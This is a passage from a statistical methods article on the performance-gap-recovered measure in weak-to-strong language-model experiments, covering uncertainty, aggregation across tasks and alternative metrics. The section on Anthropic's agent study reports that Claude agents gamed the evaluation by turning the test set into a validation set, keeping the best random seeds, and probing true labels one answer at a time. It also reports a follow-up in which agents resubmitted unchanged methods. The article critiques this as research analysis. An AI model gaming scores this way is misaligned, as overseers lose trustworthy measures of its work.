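Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), who developed the measure, set a threshold of four standard errors for the total effect. The reason, according to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, is that confidence intervals for the proportion are wide unless the effect is larger than that. Freedman later used simulations to compare Fieller's method with the delta method for this ratio in *Confidence intervals and statistical power of the 'Validation' ratio*.

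The formulas above show what the rule would mean for PGR. The table assumes that the measured PGR is 0.5 and that the accuracies are independent and have equal standard errors.

| Gap, in standard errors of the gap | 95% interval, delta method | 95% interval, Fieller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.35 to 1.35 | −3.76 to 4.76 |
| 3 | −0.07 to 1.07 | −0.25 to 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.22 to 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
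| 10 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.41 to 0.59 |

When the gap is four standard errors wide, Fieller's interval for a student halfway across it just excludes 0 and 1, because the student is two standard errors above its supervisor and two below its ceiling. So the rule carries over to PGR, but only as a minimum. An experiment that barely meets it can show little more than that the student closed some but not all of the gap.

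The threshold of three standard errors in *Ratios* marks where the delta method's coverage becomes acceptable over many experiments. In a single experiment at that threshold, the interval can still be noticeably too short, as the second row shows.

More useful claims need wider gaps. Estimating a PGR of 0.5 to within 0.1 either way requires a gap of about 17 standard errors. Showing that a student with a measured PGR of 0.75 closed more than half the gap requires about 7. The ImageNet gaps are 10 and 28 standard errors wide, counting only the sampling error from test items. The gap behind Shi and colleagues' PGR of 1.205 is 3.4 standard errors wide.

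The best time to apply the rule is before training any students, which is possible because the gap depends only on the supervisor and the ceiling. Dropping a task after seeing its PGR can lead to selective reporting, and even dropping it because its measured gap is small favours tasks whose measured gaps are too large by chance. If the planned gap is too narrow, a larger test set can reduce sampling error, but only more training runs can reduce the uncertainty that comes from training.

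## Combining results from many tasks

Researchers usually run weak-to-strong experiments on several tasks and want one number to summarize the results. Suppose the gaps between supervisor and ceiling on three tasks are 30, 20 and 1 points, and the students gain 15, 10 and −2 points over their supervisors. The PGRs are 0.5, 0.5 and −2.

| Summary | Result | Weighting | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
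| Mean of the PGRs | −0.33 | Every task counts equally | What is the expected PGR on a task picked at random? |
| Median of the PGRs | 0.50 | Only the middle task counts | What PGR do half the tasks reach? |
| Pooled ratio (total gain / total gap) | 0.45 | Every point of gap counts equally | What share of all the missing accuracy did the students recover? |

In the mean, a point of accuracy on the task with the narrowest gap counts 30 times as much as a point on the task with the widest. If the student on the narrowest-gap task had scored one point higher, the mean would have risen from −0.33 to 0, and the pooled ratio only from 0.45 to 0.47. If that task's ceiling had been one point lower, its gap would have been zero and the mean undefined, while the pooled ratio would have been 0.46. The median is stable, but it can hide a severe failure, since it would still be 0.5 if that student had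 finished 20 points below its supervisor.

The pooled ratio equals the PGR calculated from the average W, S and C. If the nine accuracies have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1 point, the pooled ratio has a standard error of 0.04, about the same as the PGR for the task with the widest gap.

When the gaps are similar, the choice between mean, median and pooled ratio hardly matters. For the three language tasks from Lang and colleagues, with gaps of 23 to 29 points, the mean PGR is 0.24, the median 0.21 and the pooled ratio 0.25. The gaps varied more for the best students in Shi and colleagues' four settings, from 5.6 to 27.3 points. Their mean PGR is 1.15 and their median 1.21, but the pooled ratio is only 1.05 because the one student below its ceiling had by far the widest gap.

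Pooling gives more weight to tasks with large gaps. If a student closes 10 points of a 50-point gap in chess and 4 points of a 5-point gap in reward modelling, the pooled ratio is about 0.25, even though the separate ratios are 0.2 and 0.8. Researchers adopted PGR because points aren't comparable across such different tasks, but pooling treats them as comparable. Pooling works best within a group of similar tasks, with a separate figure for each group.

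### Medians in the 2023 results

Burns and colleagues took the medians of accuracy and PGR separately across their 22 language tasks. Their PGR curve is therefore not the PGR of the median accuracies plotted beside it. Three invented tasks show the difference.

| | W (%) | S (%) | C (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 0.25 |
| Task 2 | 60 | 80 | 85 | 0.80 |
| Task 3 | 70 | 72 | 95 | 0.08 |
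| Median of the column | 60 | 72 | 90 | 0.25 |

The PGR calculated from the median accuracies is (72 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.40, while the median of the tasks' PGRs is 0.25. Each median accuracy comes from a different task, so the 0.40 doesn't correspond to any actual experiment. Checking the published PGRs requires the plots for individual tasks. Burns and colleagues provide these but replace the datasets' names with numbers for confidentiality.

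They used averages elsewhere in the same paper, in an experiment with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a frozen model's internal activations. Probes trained with true labels averaged 72 per cent on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 82 for full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before fitting the probes raised their average to 78, which they describe as closing 60 per cent of the gap. This is a ratio of averages, (78 − 72)/(82 − 72), so it isn't directly comparable with their median PGRs.

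Burns and colleagues report another average that is hard to interpret because they don't define the ± after it. They added the supervisor's answer to every prompt to make imitation trivially easy. The average PGR across tasks was then 0.002 ± 0.003 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 ± 0.108 with the method that rewards confidence. If 0.108 is the standard deviation between tasks, and all 22 tasks were included, the standard error is 0.023 and the average is two standard errors above zero. If 0.108 is the standard error, the average is only 0.4 standard errors above zero.

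Under either reading, 0.046 is far below the PGR of around 0.8 that they report for the original tasks, so their main conclusion that very little generalisation remains when imitation is easy still holds. Their claim that the confidence method still improves on plain fine-tuning is less certain, because the improvement could come from a few tasks.

The error bars in a chart of median PGRs are labelled, as standard errors of the mean. This slightly favours the second reading of the ±, but the standard error of the mean is an odd match for a median. With normally distributed data, a median's standard error is about 25 per cent larger than a mean's. A few extreme PGRs can instead make the mean's standard error much too large for the median.

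### Borrowing from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers also average scores scaled between two reference points. On Atari games, for example, they usually set a random player's score to 0 and an average human's to 1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when such averages are based on only a few training runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games, then sampled smaller sets of those runs.

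"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" shows that a few outlying games can dominate the mean, while scores of zero on nearly half the games leave the median unchanged. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For one algorithm, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, more than a third of its average lead over a rival.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This would reduce the influence of extreme PGRs, but it can't distinguish those caused by a tiny denominator from those caused by a real failure. It could discard the PGR from the collapse of Guo and Yang's Llama3-8B student on ETHICS as readily as the nearly identical PGR that came from a one-point gap on GSM8K.

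The performance profile, another of their recommendations, suits PGR better. It plots the share of scores above each possible threshold. For a threshold t, a task with a positive gap counts if S − W > t × (C − W). This avoids dividing by the gap, and an extreme PGR doesn't stretch the plot.

Intervals for any of these averages have to include the error in W and C. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler bootstrap for its own normalised scores, which holds the reference scores fixed. For PGR, this would leave out much of the uncertainty. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses a more suitable procedure, which averages normalised scores over six experimental setups and recalculates both reference scores in every bootstrap draw.

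That procedure also clips the normalised scores, which would be risky for PGR because it can make noise look like progress. Suppose a student's true PGR is 0, with a standard error of 0.5. If researchers raise every negative value to 0 and lower every value above 1 to 1, the average over many repetitions will be about 0.2.

### Several supervisors for one student

A student that learns from several supervisors has several values of W. Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, trained students on labels from three or five small models, calculated PGR against each supervisor and reported the average. Since S and C are the same each time, the average simplifies to

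average PGR = 1 − (C − S) × (average of 1/D)

The best supervisor has the narrowest gap and therefore the largest 1/D, so it has the most influence on the average PGR. This made little difference in the experiments. For the best student on each task, the average PGR and the pooled ratio were within 0.01 of each other. The gaps ranged from 16.7 to 21.3 points on SciQ. In slot filling, where a model picks out details such as times and names from a request, they ranged from 6.8 to 9.7 points on a scale that gives partial credit. But if one of the slot-filling supervisors had been a point below the ceiling, the best student's PGR against it would have been −1.7.

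The average can also hide a failure. In one slot-filling method, five supervisors jointly chose a single answer for each training example. The student scored 0.671, and its average PGR was 0.037, which looks like a very small success. But the supervisors scored 0.651, 0.660, 0.665, 0.676 and 0.680, so the student did worse than two of them. Its PGR against the best supervisor alone was −0.13.

Averaging is a reasonable way to measure how much the student improved on a supervisor picked at random, such as when nobody knows which supervisor is best. But the average doesn't show that the student improved on everything the supervisors could offer. For that, the student should beat the best supervisor and probably also the supervisors' majority vote.

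Changing the set of supervisors also changes PGR. On SciQ, a student trained only on TinyLlama's labels and a student trained on all five supervisors' labels both scored 0.832. The first student's PGR was 0.603, while the second's average PGR was 0.641. The second figure is higher only because TinyLlama was the best of the five supervisors.

Cui and colleagues define their ± as the standard deviation over three training runs. One slot-filling student, trained on labels from OPT-1.3B, had a PGR of −0.066 ± 0.715. The performance gap was 8.3 points, but the student's score had a standard deviation of 5.9 points between runs, which made its PGR almost meaningless. If the students' runs are independent, this student contributes about 86 per cent of the variance in the average PGR of the five students trained on one supervisor each.

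### Leaving tasks out

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had Qwen1.5 0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets. These were the 22 from Burns and colleagues, with SciQ counted twice (with and without its supporting text), and two others. The team calculated PGR from ROC AUC rather than accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can rank items perfectly and still have poor accuracy if its cut-off between yes and no is in the wrong place, so the two versions of PGR aren't interchangeable.

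The team dropped four datasets on which the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999. This was sensible, because the gap on such a task is less than 0.001 and PGR would be meaningless. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 remaining datasets. Even if the student had done worse than its supervisor on all four dropped datasets, 21 successes out of 25 would be strong evidence that students tend to beat their supervisors.

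In general, though, the decision to exclude a task should depend only on W and C. Suppose the supervisor scores 0.9995 and the ceiling is 0.9999. The task would meet the condition for being dropped if the student scored 0.9997, but not if the student scored 0.95, and the resulting PGR of −124 would then go into the average.

EleutherAI also tried probes fitted to the strong model's activations. Some had such low PGRs that the team left them off the first plot, which they disclosed in the post. Readers can still see that the probes did badly on many datasets, but they can't calculate the mean. An arrow at the edge of the plot, labeled with the number of missing points, would keep the scale readable and at least show how many were left out. When tuning the probes, the team plotted the difference between the probes' AUC and the weak labels' AUC, which can't reach such extreme values.

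Dropping every task where the supervisor beats the ceiling is not enough, because tasks with very small gaps remain. For one pair of models, Guo and Yang left two of four PGRs blank. One of the two remaining values is computed from the one-point GSM8K gap, and averaging the two would give that value half the weight.

A minimum gap seems the obvious remedy, but it introduces a bias if researchers apply it to the same measurements they use for PGR. A measured gap can be too wide because C came out too high or because W came out too low. If W came out too low, the student's gain is too large as well. When the two accuracies have equal and independent errors, each accounts on average for half of the excess. With an excess of x points, the expected values give

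(true gain + x/2) / (true gap + x)

Keeping only tasks with a large measured gap pulls PGR towards 0.5, which makes ineffective methods look better than they are and effective ones look worse. Suppose many tasks have a true gap of 3 points, each accuracy has a standard error of 1 point, and researchers keep only tasks with a measured gap of at least 4 points. The average measured gap among those tasks is 4.8 points. If the students had gained nothing, the pooled ratio would be about 0.19 instead of 0. If they had matched the ceiling, it would be about 0.81 instead of 1.

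Filtering on separate data avoids this. Researchers can measure W and C on validation questions, keep the tasks whose gap passes a threshold, and calculate PGR on separate test questions. Luck on one set of questions then doesn't carry over to the other, as with the split test set for supervisor sweeps. Researchers should fix the threshold in advance, for example at a gap of four standard errors, and use it for every method. They should also publish W, S and C for the dropped tasks so that readers can check whether excluding them changes the conclusion.

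Filtering tasks on one set of questions and measuring results on another doesn't correct for luck in training. A supervisor whose training run went badly will score low on both sets, so a claim about the training recipe needs a filter based on other training runs.

A pooled ratio often needs no filter. Each of the four saturated datasets would have changed both EleutherAI's total gap and its total gain by less than 0.001. Averages in points don't need a filter either. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, for example, averages each method's distance to the ceiling in points.

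### Testing a difference across tasks

EleutherAI compared plain fine-tuning with fine-tuning on a loss that rewards confidence, and the confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 tasks. If the two methods were equally good and the tasks independent, it would do better on 16 or more tasks about 1.3 per cent of the time. The team used two tests that also account for the size of each difference, and these gave weaker evidence of a difference. A paired t-test, which checks whether the mean difference is above zero, gave p = 0.135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of wins and losses, gave p = 0.079.

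These results are compatible because the changed loss tended to win by a little and lose by more. If there were no ties, the Wilcoxon result implies that when the 21 margins are ranked from smallest to largest, its five defeats had an average rank of about 15 and its wins about 10. The changed loss probably helps on most tasks of this kind, but, as the team concluded, the evidence that it helps on average is weak. All these p-values are one-sided, so they would double in a test that allowed for harm. The team also tried two other changed losses, and picking the best of three makes a low p-value weaker evidence.

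Pairing by task is appropriate when two methods have run on the same tasks with the same supervisors and ceilings. It removes the effect of large differences in difficulty between tasks. The difference in PGR on a task is then the difference between the two students' scores divided by D, so a t-test on PGR again gives narrow gaps too much weight. Testing the differences in accuracy instead avoids this.

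Each task is one observation in such a test. Using five supervisors or three seeds on one dataset doesn't add observations, so researchers should average those results before running the test. Two closely related datasets, such as the two versions of SciQ, provide less evidence than two independent ones.

If the claim concerns only the tasks in the experiment, it depends on the errors within each task and doesn't need a test across tasks. A claim about other tasks of the same kind needs results from a good number of tasks. A sign test counts only wins and losses, so even three wins in three tasks give a one-sided p-value of 0.125. The two-sided version can't reach the 5 per cent level with fewer than six tasks. The table gives the number of independent tasks that a two-sided paired t-test needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

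| Mean difference, as a multiple of its standard deviation across tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 128 |

EleutherAI's p-value of 0.135 corresponds to a mean difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. If that is the true effect size, even a one-sided test would need about 100 tasks to detect it reliably, nearly five times as many as the team had.

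With only a few tasks, showing each result is better than averaging them. Wen and colleagues reported PGR separately for chat, mathematics and coding. Both of the training methods they carried over from chat worked on mathematics, but one failed on coding. They linked the failure to that method's heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code. An average over the three tasks would have hidden the pattern that led them to this explanation.

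## Other measures to report beside or instead of the ratio

PGR becomes unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, because it divides by that gap. The alternatives in the table don't divide by it, but they measure different things. In the near-chance case, the supervisor scores 52 per cent and its student 71. In the near-peer case, they score 88 and 89. In both cases the ceiling is 90, and F, the accuracy of the strong model after training on a small set of true labels, is 80. The ± is one standard error, assuming that each accuracy has an independent standard error of 1 point.

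| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Near-chance supervisor | Near-peer supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | (S − W)/(C − W) | What share of the gap did the student close? | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.50 ± 0.61 |
| Accuracy plot | W, S and C | How accurate is each model? | 52, 71, 90 (each ± 1) | 88, 89, 90 (each ± 1) |
| Absolute gain | S − W | By how many points did the student beat its supervisor? | 19 ± 1.4 | 1 ± 1.4 |
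| Distance to the ceiling | C − S | How many points did training on weak labels cost? | 19 ± 1.4 | 1 ± 1.4 |
| Error ratio | (1 − S)/(1 − W) | How many errors does the student make for each one its supervisor makes? | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.11 |
| Share of headroom | (S − W)/(1 − W) | How far did the student get from its supervisor's score towards a perfect one? | 0.40 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.11 |
| Outperforming ratio | (1 − F)/(1 − S) | Did weak supervision beat training the strong model on a few true labels? | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 1.82 ± 0.19 |
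| Prediction difference | Share of questions that student and ceiling answer differently | How much did weak labels change the model's answers? | At least 19% | At least 1% |

### Accuracy, gain and distance

An accuracy plot has the supervisors ordered by size or pretraining compute along the horizontal axis, with one curve each for W, S and C. A line at the zero-shot baseline shows whether training on a near-chance supervisor's labels helped. With a near-peer supervisor, the three points almost coincide and their error bars overlap, which shows that there is hardly any gap to recover.

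Plotting the student's accuracy against the supervisor's size keeps errors in W from shifting points sideways, because size is known exactly. But size can be a poor guide to skill. In Yang and colleagues' MATH experiment, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma outscored the 7-billion-parameter Llama2. When size and skill disagree like this, W is the better horizontal axis.

The standard error of the absolute gain does not change as the gap narrows. With a near-chance supervisor, the gain has the same weakness as PGR, because a student that already knew the task gets credit for beating a very low score.

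The distance to the ceiling avoids that problem because it doesn't contain W. A student at 71 per cent with a ceiling of 90 is 19 points short whether its supervisor scored 52 or 70. The distance does depend on a well-trained ceiling model, since a ceiling 2 points too low makes every student's distance 2 points too small.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* reports both accuracy and PGR, so readers can work out the distance to the ceiling. With one method of combining five supervisors, two versions of the training loss gave accuracies of 83.2 and 85.5 per cent, against a ceiling of 89.8 per cent. The distance fell from 6.6 points to 4.3, while the average PGR rose from 0.643 to 0.768.

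For a single task with a fixed supervisor and ceiling, gain, distance and PGR all rank training methods in the same order. When averaged over several tasks, gain and distance still agree, because they add up to the gap, which is the same for every method. The average PGR can rank the methods differently.

### Reward models tested on unfamiliar preferences

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports a real case of this disagreement. It uses six datasets of human or AI preferences, three about helpful replies and three about harmless ones. Each experiment trains the supervisor and student on one dataset, then tests them on that dataset and the other two of its kind. With two model families, Llama and Qwen, this gives 12 in-domain results and 24 out-of-domain ones, each averaged over three seeds.

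The study compares four methods. The first trains on weak labels alone, and the second adds a reward for confidence. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons that help the weak model choose its labels. ANCHOR, the study's own method, penalises the student when its internal representations move far from those of the pretrained model.

The distances in the table are the study's averages. The average PGRs come from applying the formula to its published accuracies.

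| Method | Mean PGR, in-domain | Mean PGR without the two narrowest gaps | Mean distance to ceiling, in-domain (points) | Mean distance to ceiling, out of domain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.41 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 6.37 |
| Confidence reward | 1.96 | 0.15 | 1.56 | 6.27 |
| SEAM | −1.03 | −4.13 | 8.73 | 8.05 |
| ANCHOR | 4.04 | 1.03 | −0.11 | 5.45 |

Rewarding confidence beats plain training on average PGR but does worse on average distance. It also does worse on average PGR when the two narrowest gaps are excluded. Those gaps, both with Qwen models, were 0.26 and 0.08 points. The 0.08-point gap, on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, is about one of 1,222 test comparisons. SEAM's student gained 3.36 points there and got a PGR of 42, which the study prints as "4.2k" per cent. The study acknowledges the problem in a note, and says it includes PGR for comparison with earlier work.

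ANCHOR's negative average distance is not a problem, because the distance is never a denominator and a minus sign always means that the student beat its ceiling, even if the supervisor did too. Negative distances can be averaged like any other values. But the average doesn't show how widely the results vary, from a student 2.49 points above its ceiling to one 3.16 points below.

Publishing the accuracies also lets readers check the summary figures. For the Llama student trained with ANCHOR on UltraFeedback, the reported gain implies an accuracy of 77.26 per cent, but the full list of accuracies gives 77.84. The average of −0.11 matches the higher figure. The lower figure would give an average of −0.07, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

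Out of domain, the ceiling models trained on true labels from the new dataset, so 5.22 points of each method's average distance from the ceiling come from the change of dataset. The rest comes from the weak labels: 1.15 points for plain training, 1.05 for the confidence reward, 2.83 for SEAM and 0.23 for ANCHOR. ANCHOR therefore removed most of the loss that better use of weak labels could remove, even though its total distance of 5.45 is only modestly lower than the confidence reward's 6.27.

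PGR would have been undefined in one of these tests if the study had used a ceiling trained on the original dataset. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen supervisor and the strong model trained on true labels both scored 81.50 per cent on the RAIL dataset, so the gap between them is zero. The students' distances from that ceiling are still informative. ANCHOR's student scored 0.93 points above it and SEAM's scored 2.67 points below.

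The study also reports the student's absolute gain over its supervisor on new datasets, minus any shortfall on the dataset it was trained on. A Llama student trained with SEAM on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on the Anthropic Helpful dataset but finished 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.72. ANCHOR's student gained 8.19 points in the same test and had no shortfall to subtract.

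### Measuring against a perfect score

The error ratio and the share of headroom always add up to 1, so reporting both adds no information. The share of headroom is PGR with the ceiling set at 100 per cent, and has the same form as Hake's normalized gain in physics teaching. It equals PGR × (C − W)/(1 − W).

With a supervisor at 88 per cent and a ceiling of 90, PGR divides by 2 points and the share of headroom divides by 12, which is why the share has a much smaller standard error in the opening table. The share becomes unstable only when the supervisor is nearly perfect, as on the four saturated datasets that EleutherAI dropped. With a near-chance supervisor on a yes/no task, the share is steady because its denominator is about 50 points, but prior knowledge inflates both the share and the absolute gain.

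A perfect score makes sense as a reference point only if a model could reach it. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) used the share of headroom in a setting where a perfect score was plausible. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own solutions to text-editing problems that an exact checker had confirmed. Each problem came from a known program, so a solution always existed.

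Strozzi tested whether training helped most on the kind of problem where the model was weakest. Problem groups with low starting scores tend to gain more points for the same effort, so Strozzi divided each gain by the remaining headroom. Strozzi also used another group that started low as a control, in case any low-scoring group would have improved more. The starting score was the model's own, so it corresponds to Z in a weak-to-strong experiment rather than W.

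In preference data, by contrast, people disagree about which reply is better, so even a model trained on true labels may reach only 72 per cent. If the supervisor scores 60, a student that matches this ceiling has covered 30 per cent of the headroom. Guo and Yang's gap on GSM8K was only one point, and a student that matched the ceiling there would have covered about 1 per cent. Both students would have a PGR of 1. Their low shares of headroom make them look like failures of the weak labels, when the shares are low because of the strong model's own limits.

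### Training on a few true labels instead

The supervisor usually learns its task from true labels, which could instead be used to train the strong model directly. The outperforming ratio compares these two options. *Discrepancies are Virtue* defines it as the directly trained model's error divided by the student's, using squared error after removing the unavoidable noise in the labels. The formula in the opening table is the equivalent for accuracy. A ratio above 1 means weak supervision did better, while a ratio below 1 means direct training would have been more accurate and taken fewer resources.

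W and C don't appear in the formula, so a narrow gap between them doesn't distort the result. The ratio does become unstable when the student is almost perfect, because the denominator is the student's error, which is then close to zero.

A student can have a positive PGR and still do worse than a strong model trained directly on the true labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* simulated a strong model that uses 100 features and a weak model that uses 200. When 90 features overlapped, the student beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model. When only 10 overlapped, the student could beat both with a moderate number of true labels and enough weak labels, but direct training overtook it as the number of true labels grew.

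In the same simulations, PGR and the outperforming ratio could both fall as the supervisor got more true labels. This can happen without the student getting worse, because more true labels also improve the models the student is compared with, and the ratios fall if those models improve faster than the student does.

We would learn little from the outperforming ratio in the design Burns and colleagues used. Their supervisor trains on true labels for half the data, and a strong model trained on that half would be about as good as the ceiling, so the ratio would usually be below 1. The ratio is more useful when true labels are scarce and unlabeled questions are plentiful.

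### Comparing the answers themselves

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, which measures based on accuracy can't detect. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compare the student's predictions directly with the ceiling's by taking the average squared difference between them. When both models give definite answers to yes/no questions, this is the share of questions on which they disagree.

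In the invented 1,000-question test used earlier for the paired standard error, W scored 60 per cent, S 75 and C 90. If the questions are yes/no, the student and ceiling disagree on 210 of them, with the ceiling right on 180 and the student on 30. The prediction difference is therefore 21 per cent, but their accuracies differ by only 15 points because subtracting them lets the student's 30 better answers cancel 30 of its worse ones.

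Xue and colleagues connect the prediction difference to the student's error in three ways:

- If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the prediction difference is nearly equal to the student's error.
- Under some technical conditions on the models' representations and training, the student's error is approximately the prediction difference plus the ceiling's error.
- In general, the square root of the student's error is at most the sum of the square roots of the other two.

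For example, if the prediction difference is 0.04 and the ceiling's error is 0.01, the student's error is about 0.05 if the technical conditions hold, and at most 0.09 whether or not they do.

Researchers can measure disagreement on new, unlabelled test questions, although they still need true labels to train the ceiling model. The measure also works well with near-peer supervisors. A student that copies a supervisor with 88 per cent accuracy is 2 points below a ceiling of 90, but it may disagree with the ceiling on up to 22 per cent of yes/no questions.

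The measure counts every disagreement with the ceiling against the student, including on questions where the student is right and the ceiling is wrong. Some of the disagreement also comes from ordinary variation between training runs. Training the ceiling twice and measuring how often the two copies disagree would give a baseline for that variation.

### Anthropic's rise from 0.23 to 0.97

Wen and colleagues reported that PGR on chat preferences rose from 0.23 for human researchers to 0.97 for AI agents. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and nine Claude agents worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours. The rise is difficult to interpret because they gave it only as a PGR. Neither the full account nor Anthropic's shorter one gives W, S or C in its text, or an interval for the 0.97.

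If both scores use the same supervisor and ceiling, the agents' student was clearly more accurate than the humans', but we can't tell by how much without knowing the accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling. The difference of 0.74 in performance gap recovered would be 14.8 percentage points of accuracy if that gap was 20 points, and 3.7 if it was 5. The team published its code and data.

The number of attempts also matters. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could do hundreds, and they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out true labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether PGR rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that cheated, but even honest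 selection from hundreds of attempts tends to raise the top score.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 separately trained models. Averaging predictions often improves accuracy, whatever labels the models were trained on. If the ceiling was a single model, part of the 0.93 may come from the averaging. Recomputing the PGR with a ceiling that also combined 16 models would show whether it does.

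The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence because the agents hadn't developed their methods on those tasks, although the researchers could still adjust the methods' settings for each task. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but failed on coding.

The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. This time they reported the result in points. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which they described as within the noise. They didn't publish the size of the noise, or the supervisor and ceiling scores needed to compare this result with the earlier PGRs. They suspect they drew out the model's own preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

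Anthropic's full account describes the method it moved to production as one of the top ideas, with a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task. Anthropic's summary instead calls it the most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's gains vanished in production. Comparing the PGR of 0.97 with the production result of 0.5 points therefore compares different methods as well as different units. The production result is still disappointing, but it doesn't show that the method with a PGR of 0.97 failed.

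Replacing PGR with another score wouldn't stop this kind of selection. In a follow-up project, Anthropic (2026) scored agents on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from random variation. The team excluded the 2.4 per cent of entries in which it detected cheating.

### Choosing between supervisors

Li and Cai give reasons to distrust choosing a supervisor by either its accuracy or its PGR when the goal is to produce the best student.

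In the simplest of their linear models, the student inherits only the part of the supervisor's squared error that it can represent, and filters out the rest. If the student can also represent the true pattern, its error is the inherited part, its gain over the supervisor is the filtered part, and the ceiling's error is zero. PGR is then the filtered part divided by the supervisor's total error.

The three supervisors in the table are invented.

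| Supervisor | Inherited error | Filtered error | Supervisor's error | Student's error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| C | 1.5 | 13.5 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.90 |

Supervisor A is the most accurate, and supervisor C has the highest PGR and the largest gain, but supervisor B produces the best student. C's PGR is highest because C makes many mistakes that the student can't copy, even though the student also inherits more error from C than from B.

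Li and Cai treat the supervisor's error, the student's gain and the student's error as separate objectives. They prove that when a team mixes labels from several supervisors, the mixture with the largest gain can be arbitrarily worse than the mixture that produces the best student.

They also show that unlabelled data may not be enough to choose a supervisor. In one of their examples, two situations look identical without true labels, but the same supervisor's student has an error 3 units lower than the supervisor's in one and 1 unit higher in the other. A modest set of true labels can distinguish them, and the number needed depends partly on how many supervisors are being compared.

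These proofs apply to linear students and squared error, so they don't establish how often either rule picks the wrong supervisor for a language model. It is still fairly safe to conclude that a team that wants the most accurate student should train one on each supervisor's labels and compare the students' accuracies on a labelled test. If the ceiling is fixed, ranking the students by their distance from it gives the same order.

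### When PGR is still the right measure

PGR is the best of these measures for comparing tasks with different ranges. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling score 62, 67 and 72 on a preference task, and 60, 79 and 98 on a science task. The science student beat its supervisor by 19 points and the preference student by only 5. The science student also has the better error ratio, 0.53 compared with 0.87. But true labels would have added only 10 points on the preference task and 38 on the science task. PGR is 0.5 on both tasks because weak labels recovered half of what true labels would have added.

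Unlike the share of headroom, PGR also takes account of what the strong model can do. This is an advantage when researchers know the ceiling well from several training runs with a recipe that matches the student's. If the gap is also many standard errors wide, there is little reason to avoid PGR.

Each single-number measure can give the same value to experiments that went very differently. The table has an example for each, with accuracies in per cent.

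| Measure and value | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR of 0.5 | W 52, S 71, C 90 | W 88, S 89, C 90 | The student gains 19 points in experiment 1 and 1 point in experiment 2 |
| Absolute gain of 5 points | W 60, S 65, C 66 | W 60, S 65, C 95 | The student is 1 point below its ceiling in experiment 1 and 30 below in experiment 2 |
| Distance to the ceiling of 5 points | W 60, S 85, C 90 | W 84, S 85, C 90 | The student gains 25 points in experiment 1 and 1 point in experiment 2 |
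| Error ratio of 0.75, or headroom share of 0.25 | W 60, S 70, C 72 | W 60, S 70, C 95 | The student nearly matches its ceiling in experiment 1 and is far below it in experiment 2 |
| Outperforming ratio of 2 | F 60, S 80, W 70 | F 60, S 80, W 85 | The student beats its supervisor only in experiment 1 |
| Prediction difference of 10% | S 80, C 90 | S 100, C 90 | The student is worse than its ceiling in experiment 1 and perfect in experiment 2 |

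Reporting W, S and C distinguishes the two experiments in every row. Readers can also calculate PGR, gain, distance, the error ratio and the share of headroom from these three accuracies. They can't calculate the outperforming ratio, which requires another trained model, or the prediction difference, which requires the models' individual answers. The three accuracies also don't provide a single ranking, so with 22 tasks and several supervisors for each, a reader would have to compare dozens of curves.

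## A worked report on five supervisors

A team plans to train one student model on a balanced yes/no task, using five supervisors in turn. The student's ceiling is the same for all five. The team and its results are invented.

### Planning the test set

The team wants a standard error of 0.1 on PGR, which means a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 either way. Suppose PGR is 0.5, the three accuracies are near 80 per cent and their errors are independent. The delta-method formula then gives

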